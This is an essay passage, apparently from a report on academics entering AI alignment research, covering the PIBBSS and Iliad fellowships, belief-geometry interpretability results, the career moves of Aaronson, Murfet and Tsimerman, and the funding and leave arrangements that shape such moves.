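Few participants have been faculty. PIBBSS aimed its 2025 round, like the one in Cape Town, mainly at doctoral students and postdocs. By then it had supported about 50 fellows. In its funding appeal, PIBBSS named four senior academics it had helped move into AI safety, three of whom had faculty posts.

Fernando Rosas is a lecturer in informatics at the University of Sussex who studies complex systems and had published more than 125 journal articles. Rosas had seen no obvious place for theoretical work in the AI world, finding it full of engineers building bigger models and people holding vague discussions about policy. A PIBBSS retreat in March 2024 changed Rosas's mind, and Rosas became an affiliate. Rosas has since co-written several papers on how AI models represent the world. The most recent, from November 2026, lists Rosas's affiliations as Sussex, Imperial College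 London, Oxford and a London research group called XOR Labs.

Yevgeny Liokumovich, the Toronto mathematician who taught a course on AI safety in autumn 2026, was a fellow in 2024. Liokumovich works in geometric analysis, and the fellowship project was about why neural networks perform well on data they were not trained on. PIBBSS reported that Liokumovich hoped to supervise graduate students and postdocs on the subject and planned to direct students towards singular learning theory. One summer's stipend could therefore influence a whole group's research, although it is unclear how much of Liokumovich's later work depended on it.

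Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor at Touro University's law school, used the 2023 fellowship to write a proposal on tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm. Ordinarily, a victim of an AI accident might have to prove that the developer was careless. Weil proposed strict liability, which would make developers pay even if they were not careless, and punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss.

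The punitive damages are needed because some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and the worst might leave no courts to hear a claim. A developer that expects to pay only for ordinary accidents has too little reason to prevent these disasters. Suppose an AI system causes $10 million of damage in an accident that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the larger disaster was $1 billion, and a court could add a sum on that scale to the $10 million. Companies would then have a financial reason to avoid the risk before the disaster happened. But a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never occurred, and the approach works only if smaller accidents come first.

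PIBBSS described Weil as having moved "to AI alignment", but the proposal is closer to AI governance, because it gives companies a reason to make their systems safe and leaves them to work out how. Weil is still at Touro, is also a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and says that the fellowship "gave me my start in AI safety". Weil later joined PIBBSS's board, so this testimonial is not quite disinterested. But the paper did come out of the programme, and an alignment researcher without legal training probably would not have written it.

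### Adam Shai and the geometry of belief

PIBBSS's best-known result came from Adam Shai, who was not a professor. Shai has a doctorate from Caltech and had spent more than a decade studying the neural basis of intelligent behaviour, most recently as a researcher at Stanford, according to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*. As a PIBBSS affiliate, Shai worked with the physicist Paul Riechers and others to apply computational mechanics to AI. This theory describes what an observer must remember about a process to predict it.

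Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B, and produces a 0 or a 1 at each step. In state A it emits a 1 with probability 0.8, and in state B with probability 0.3. After each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who sees only the digits starts with even odds and then sees a 1. The probability that the machine was in state A is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

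But the machine may have switched after emitting the digit, so the probability that it is in state A for the next step is

0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68

If the next digit is a 0, the same calculation lowers the observer's belief in A to about 0.40. These probabilities are all the observer needs to remember, however long the sequence gets. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, combine both steps in one formula:

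η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

η is the list of probabilities before the observer sees the symbol *x*, and η′ is the list afterwards. Each entry of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance that a machine in one state emits *x* and moves to another. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the new numbers, and dividing by it makes them add up to 1. In the example, (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by 0.55 gives (0.68, 0.32).

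With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For one simple three-state machine, the beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The researchers trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict this machine's output, giving it only strings of letters. At each position in a string, they recorded the 64 numbers that made up the transformer's internal activity. They then looked for the flat slice through that 64-dimensional space that best matched the correct beliefs, and found the fractal there.

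They ran controls to check that they hadn't found the pattern just because they were searching for it. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fractal collapsed to a point. When they fitted the match on a fifth of the data, it also held for the rest. They then trained a transformer on a process in which different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions further ahead. Distances between the network's internal states closely followed distances between the beliefs (an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only loosely followed differences in the next prediction (0.31). The network had kept information about the more distant future, although it was trained to predict only the next symbol.

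If large language models work like this, developers might be able to check what a model has inferred about its user or its situation without relying on what it writes. In 2024 that was a distant prospect, because the hidden machines had only three to five states and alphabets of two or three symbols, and Shai and colleagues had not tested whether the network used these beliefs to make its predictions.

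Shai and Riechers founded a research organisation, Simplex, to develop the work. An early puzzle was how a transformer, which processes a whole passage in parallel, could represent beliefs that an observer updates one step at a time. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), which PIBBSS and MATS helped to fund, found that the network's first attention layer forms an approximate belief by adding up separate contributions from earlier positions. Simplex (2025) also trained models on tosses of 29 coins with different biases. When the coin was fair, the models' predictions got worse at first and then recovered, because a few heads in a row look like evidence of a biased coin until more tosses are seen.

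*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) later studied a larger process, made by combining five independent processes into a single stream of symbols. Tracking all the combinations together would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. The network used about 10. This matters because real text would have far too many combinations for any model to track.

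In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, including Rosas, tested whether a network uses its beliefs. They trained a transformer on two simulated agents that respond to each other, then replaced its belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence. Its predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. The same method could not steer some other processes.

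These networks all learned from artificial data. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whose author thanks Shai and Riechers for their support, describes a search for similar structures in a language model trained on ordinary text. Only one candidate passed both main tests: it helped predict the model's output, and altering it changed that output as expected. The theory has done well on small problems, but there is still little evidence that it describes the models people use.

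### What a fellowship costs

In January 2025, PIBBSS estimated that an extra $30,000 would pay for one more fellow for three months. If the fellowship affected 12 in every 20 fellows, as the organisers believed it had in 2022, the cost would be $50,000 per researcher affected. If only the 6 to 10 who made interesting progress are counted, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $100,000 each.

These figures are rough. They leave out most of the organisation's running costs, and the organisers would presumably have ranked an extra fellow below those they already planned to take. There is also no comparison group. PIBBSS interviewed about 20 people in 2022 who did not become fellows, and their later careers would have given some idea of what happens without the programme.

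Ryan Kidd of MATS, who gave PIBBSS $25,000, thought MATS had the better overall mix of projects. But Kidd also thought PIBBSS supported speculative research that other institutions neglected and that might prove critical if alignment turned out to be very hard. Kidd considered PIBBSS better suited to developing people who connect theory with experiment, partly because MATS chooses participants to fit its mentors' existing plans. Kidd singled out Shai, Weil and Martín Soto, who worked on decision theory, as examples. Kidd admitted not really knowing how to evaluate such research, and worried that PIBBSS was moving towards more mainstream interpretability work.

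### The Iliad Fellowship

Iliad, which runs the ILIAD conference on alignment theory, recruits for mathematical ability rather than knowledge of natural or social systems. Its fellowship grew out of a six-week residency in applied mathematics that it ran with PIBBSS. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) describes three months of mentored research in London and a separate month-long course for people who need an introduction to alignment. Applicants do not need a doctorate. For the autumn 2026 round, *Announcing* listed an allowance of $6,000 a month for travel and housing and gave "estimated mathematical strength" as the basis for selection.

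This is close to John Wentworth's view of whom the field needs, but it offers less to someone like Weil, whose contribution depended on knowing the law. Iliad is also growing faster. It added three groups, starting in October, November and December, because it expects advanced AI soon and wants to bring people into alignment before then (Iliad, 2026). Its autumn fellows were due to finish on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to compare their results with those of PIBBSS.

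## What do established academics give up, and what can they keep?

A professor who spends three months on a fellowship gives up little more than that time. A longer move can mean losing a secure job, students and grants, a reputation built over decades, and the freedom to publish and to criticise an employer.

Established academics do not always take a pay cut when they move. The number theorist Ken Ono left the University of Virginia for an AI company, though not to work on alignment. According to Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it*, his salary is similar to his old one and he also has shares. Scott Aaronson, who worked for OpenAI as a temporary contractor, had no equity.

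Students often lose out when an academic leaves. When Aaronson announced his leave in 2022, a reader of his blog asked whether he would still teach his course on quantum information. He replied that he would not, and that the students who had counted on it "gave me more pause than anything else". Grants are also hard to take along, since funders usually pay them to a university for a particular project.

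Established academics keep only part of their reputation when they move into alignment research. Aaronson had spent 20 years on the theory of quantum computing, but he admitted to feeling "a little bit sheepish" about lecturing on AI safety after five months in the subject (Aaronson, 2022). He gave up less than he might have because he planned to keep doing complexity theory and apply it to AI. A professor who has to learn to run experiments on AI models begins with less relevant expertise.

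### Four moves compared

| Person | University post | Move | What he kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | Professor, Texas | Leave to OpenAI, 2022–2024 | His post, his students and 30% of his time for university work |
| Daniel Murfet | Mathematician, Melbourne | Resignation to join Timaeus, early 2025 | His research subject and links with mathematicians |
| Ben Levinstein | Associate professor, Illinois | Leave to Anthropic, permanent from autumn 2026 | His post, until he chose to give it up |
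| Jacob Tsimerman | Professor, Toronto | Leave to OpenAI, from summer 2026 | His post, for as long as the leave lasts |

Aaronson kept the most, working mainly from home in Texas and continuing to run his university's quantum information centre. He had planned to be away for a year, but in January 2024 he told The Texas Orator (2024) that he was on leave "for a couple of years". By that May, both people who had recruited him had resigned from OpenAI, and the company was splitting up his team. His leave was already due to end that summer, and he had his university job to go back to.

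Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he had mostly avoided the subject of AI risk for 15 years, which now seemed "a huge mistake". He planned to turn part of his academic work towards AI safety, recruit students for it and apply for grants. His two years away therefore changed what he planned to do in his university job, though he expected always to see himself mainly as an academic.

Murfet gave up the most. He left a university post for a job at a non-profit, and non-profits in this field depend heavily on a few donors. In MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he writes that he was a professional mathematician until recently and left academia to direct research on AI safety, and he mentions no regrets. He had already moved from algebraic geometry into statistical learning theory while at Melbourne, so he knew what the work was like before he resigned. He also stayed in touch with mathematicians,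 and later that year he helped organise the Sydney programme on the mathematics of AI safety.

The philosopher Levinstein tried working at Anthropic before giving up a university post. Leiter reported in *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* that Levinstein had been on leave at Anthropic and would leave Illinois in autumn 2026 to continue there. Levinstein works on epistemology, decision theory and the philosophy of AI, which could all be useful in alignment. Leiter did not describe the work at Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Levinstein moved into alignment or only into an AI company.

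Leiter asked whether any tenured philosopher had done this before. Readers suggested Joshua Cohen, who went from Stanford to Apple's in-house university, and Lisa Miracchi Titus, who left a tenured post at Denver for Meta. These two examples from a comment section are weak evidence that such moves have been rare.

### Jacob Tsimerman's decision

When reporters in Philadelphia asked the four new Fields medallists on 23 July 2026 what they would do next, Tsimerman said he was joining OpenAI (Cohen, 2026, *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*). Another medallist planned to keep working on differential equations, a third wanted to experiment with AI, and the fourth did not know.

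Tsimerman had been worried about AI for some time. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways AI might kill all or most of humanity. By the time of the medal, he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He had given up part of a professor's normal work before he took leave. He had stopped taking graduate students, or at least those not engaging with AI, because he feared a conventional project would prepare them for a career that might not exist. He was also doing less mathematics, and was organising events to prepare mathematicians for the change he expected.

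The forecast also affected Tsimerman personally. He has always enjoyed mathematics as problem-solving, especially being the first to find an answer. In a May 2026 post described by the Chinese news site Ifeng, he wrote that a proof of the Zilber–Pink conjecture, a general statement, would wipe out his main area of research. Everyone in the area would have to look for new problems, which he said was disorienting and took a great deal of energy. Mathematicians could once expect such proofs to be rare, but an AI model might now produce one at any time.

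AI's progress since July may have further reduced what mathematicians give up by leaving. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) describes how about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026) reports that Google DeepMind posted its proof in December. The conjecture is in number theory, Tsimerman's own field. A mathematician who leaves mainly gives up the theorems he would have proved. If AI will soon prove them anyway, mathematics loses less by his absence, and he misses less of the competition he enjoyed.

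This reasoning depends on what role mathematicians have. Yu Deng, who received a Fields Medal on the same day, expects people to keep supplying new theories and ideas while AI fills in the technical details. Tsimerman doubts it. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he says people had also predicted that AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never do research. The DeepMind proof partly supports both views, since AI agents did the work but a mathematician, Carlo Pagano, guided them.

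The forecast also implies that an AI system that can replace Tsimerman in number theory may soon replace him in his new field, the mathematics of AI safety. His move makes most sense if the next few years matter more than later ones, because that is when developers will be deciding how far to trust these systems and people can still check some of the reasoning.

Tsimerman wants to understand how groups of AI agents behave and to prove that they will not act in unintended ways. *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) presents mathematics as a way to understand a technology's foundations precisely and rigorously. Tsimerman believes the best place for his work is inside a company that builds AI models. Companies have the most advanced systems, and outsiders cannot inspect them freely. But access varies within companies too, and some employees report having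 little more than academics do, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

Joining a company also seems odd for someone who thinks it may be building something lethal. In 2022, a reader of the LessWrong forum raised a similar doubt about Aaronson and suggested that he take a year off and work independently instead. Tsimerman has not played down the danger since announcing his move. He welcomed an open letter in which AI company employees called for the means to pause or slow development, and he argued for strict international testing of each new model.

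Tsimerman did not expect to enjoy the change much. Ultracold's *WORLD’S BEST MATHEMATICIANS DISCUSS AI WITH ME*, a journalist's account of interviewing him, says he had not yet found the same joy in AI research as in mathematics but felt compelled by the size of the risks. The notes to Jaimungal's podcast (2026), which Tsimerman recorded ten days after the medal, describe him as grieving and as leaving academia "temporarily".

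Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, thought Tsimerman's move to OpenAI was a waste. "It's like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager," he wrote, as Nichols reported. If Tsimerman's talent is as specific to number theory as Messi's is to football, mathematics has lost one of its best researchers to a job in which he is a capable beginner.

One reply is that Tsimerman is not leaving mathematics, since he wants to apply its formal language and methods of verification to AI. He has also changed subject successfully before, when he brought tools from his work on number theory into a part of geometry called Hodge theory. He likes to take expertise from one area to another where it is useful but nobody has used it yet. Peter Sarnak, his doctoral supervisor, says he "can learn anything".

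However, Hodge theory is much closer to number theory than AI safety is, and Aaronson's best-known result at OpenAI was a watermark for AI-written text rather than a contribution to alignment. Tsimerman's forecast is a better reply to Ambrogioni. Nobody expects a machine to replace Messi on his team, but if one were about to, leaving football for another job would seem more sensible.

The medal also gave Tsimerman influence that does not depend on his own research. The day after receiving it, he said he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety. Be Giant and Hemmadi reported that by September he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and become its scientific director. If the institute persuades even a few of its visiting professors to work on alignment, that may matter more than any result he proves.

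### Academic suspicion of alignment

Aaronson wrote that he kept his distance from AI alignment until he could defend it to critics by pointing to systems such as GPT-3. He could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream scientists. He concluded that the best time to join a fringe subject is when you can see how it will become respectable, but conceded that this view might be self-serving.

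That is reasonable advice for one person, but a field cannot become respectable if every respected academic waits for others to join first. In the LessWrong discussion of Aaronson's move, Englander suspected that the largest benefit of paying him would be making alignment seem normal to other academics, who might then bring their graduate students. Another reader warned that famous names from other fields might not impress people in machine learning.

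Transformer quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Much of this has faded, at least in computer science. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. It is harder to say whether people in philosophy or biology departments feel the same.

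Some academics still distrust how the field works. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. Alignment researchers also often publish on LessWrong and other forums because peer review is slow, and someone who does the same may return to academia with a list of posts that a hiring committee does not know how to judge.

### Publishing and dissent inside a company

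Aaronson signed a non-disclosure agreement when he joined OpenAI and could not discuss the abilities of its latest systems, but he could still blog about AI safety in general. Near the end of his leave, he said that as far as he knew he had not signed a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. He never wanted a job in which he had to speak for an organisation or censor himself about his main research problems.

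Permanent staff may have less freedom. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. This is one anonymous account of one company, but outsiders would struggle to detect this kind of restriction because they can't see which projects researchers avoided.

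Safety researchers at AI companies can lose their jobs in disputes with their employers. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) includes both sides' accounts.

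The three dispute the company's account and accuse it of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of doing so. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

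The public evidence does not show who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, safety researchers at a company can lose their jobs over how they share information. Tenure exists largely so that scholars can speak without that fear. A professor on leave who lost a company job this way would at least have a university job to return to.

Companies also benefit from a professor's reputation. Aaronson's critics wondered whether OpenAI had hired him mainly so that it could cite his involvement, and he admitted he could not prove otherwise. He said that people would have to judge him by his work, and that he was impressed by how seriously OpenAI's staff discussed the problem.

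### What leave is worth

Universities often pay nothing during a leave of absence, but the right to return is valuable in itself because professors cannot know in advance whether they will be good at alignment research. Suppose a professor values the rest of a university career at 100. A career in alignment would be worth 130 if it went well and 40 if it went badly, and the odds are even. Resigning at once has an expected value of

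(130 + 40) / 2 = 85

which is worse than staying. A professor on leave can find out first and go back if the work is a poor fit, so the expected value is

(130 + 100) / 2 = 115

Even with a loss of 5 for the time away, taking leave is better than staying or resigning. The right to return makes the move worth trying when it otherwise wouldn't be, and the university pays nothing. It matters most to people who are unsure, and little to someone like Murfet, who had already been doing the research for years.

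The calculation depends on the leave being long enough to find out, and many universities limit leave to about a year. Aaronson had spent a week with AI safety researchers before he started and still didn't know what he would work on, and he stayed for two years. The calculation also depends on the old job keeping its value. If Tsimerman is right about mathematics, the career he is keeping open may be worth much less by the time he wants to return to it.

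Leave can also create conflicts of interest. A professor who returns with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to judge its models favorably, and a confidentiality agreement may still restrict what they can teach or publish. Aaronson had no such shares. Tsimerman took a post at OpenAI and then became scientific director of an institute that will develop ways to measure the risks of AI, presumably including OpenAI's models. His position could become difficult if the institute's findings embarrassed the company.

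Doctoral students cannot easily pause their research while a supervisor is away. Aaronson kept working with his doctoral students, which is one reason the 30% arrangement was valuable, but either someone else had to teach his course or students who wanted to take it had to wait. Tsimerman stopped taking most new students, which will have left him with fewer to supervise but also meant turning away people who wanted to learn from him.

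### Grants for academics who stay

Professors can use grants to do alignment research without leaving their posts. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million from the institute and its partners in other governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropy. The project offers computing power and collaboration as well as money. Irving (2025) encouraged cognitive scientists and neuroscientists to apply, and wanted the project to bring more independent ideas into the field.

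Another British agency, ARIA, is funding 15 smaller projects with up to £500,000 each, or £7.5 million in total at most. They explore mathematical ways to verify, understand and control AI systems, according to ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*. One of them is an attempt to define and reduce the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, which is the problem Alice failed to solve in John Wentworth's example.

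Coefficient Giving awarded $400,000 to three researchers at the University of Southern California. They have backgrounds in automation, optimisation and reinforcement learning, and plan to develop mathematical guardrails that prevent misaligned behaviour, according to USC Viterbi's *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors* (2026). They can keep their posts and their students. Their change of field is also smaller than it would be for a number theorist or a philosopher, since reinforcement learning is already part of AI.

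Some academics seem to be waiting for such offers. In 2022 Englander reported that an adviser who was an expert on machine learning would give a good part of his time to AI safety if he could get funding. But money may also attract people who call their existing work alignment and carry on as before. Jared Kaplan observed in 2016 that scientists prefer grants that let them continue essentially the same projects.

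Grants on this scale cannot give a professor the computing power that a company can. Training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, many times the Alignment Project's initial budget. This is a serious limit for anyone who needs to experiment on the newest models, but it matters little to a psychologist testing human judges or a mathematician proving theorems about learning.
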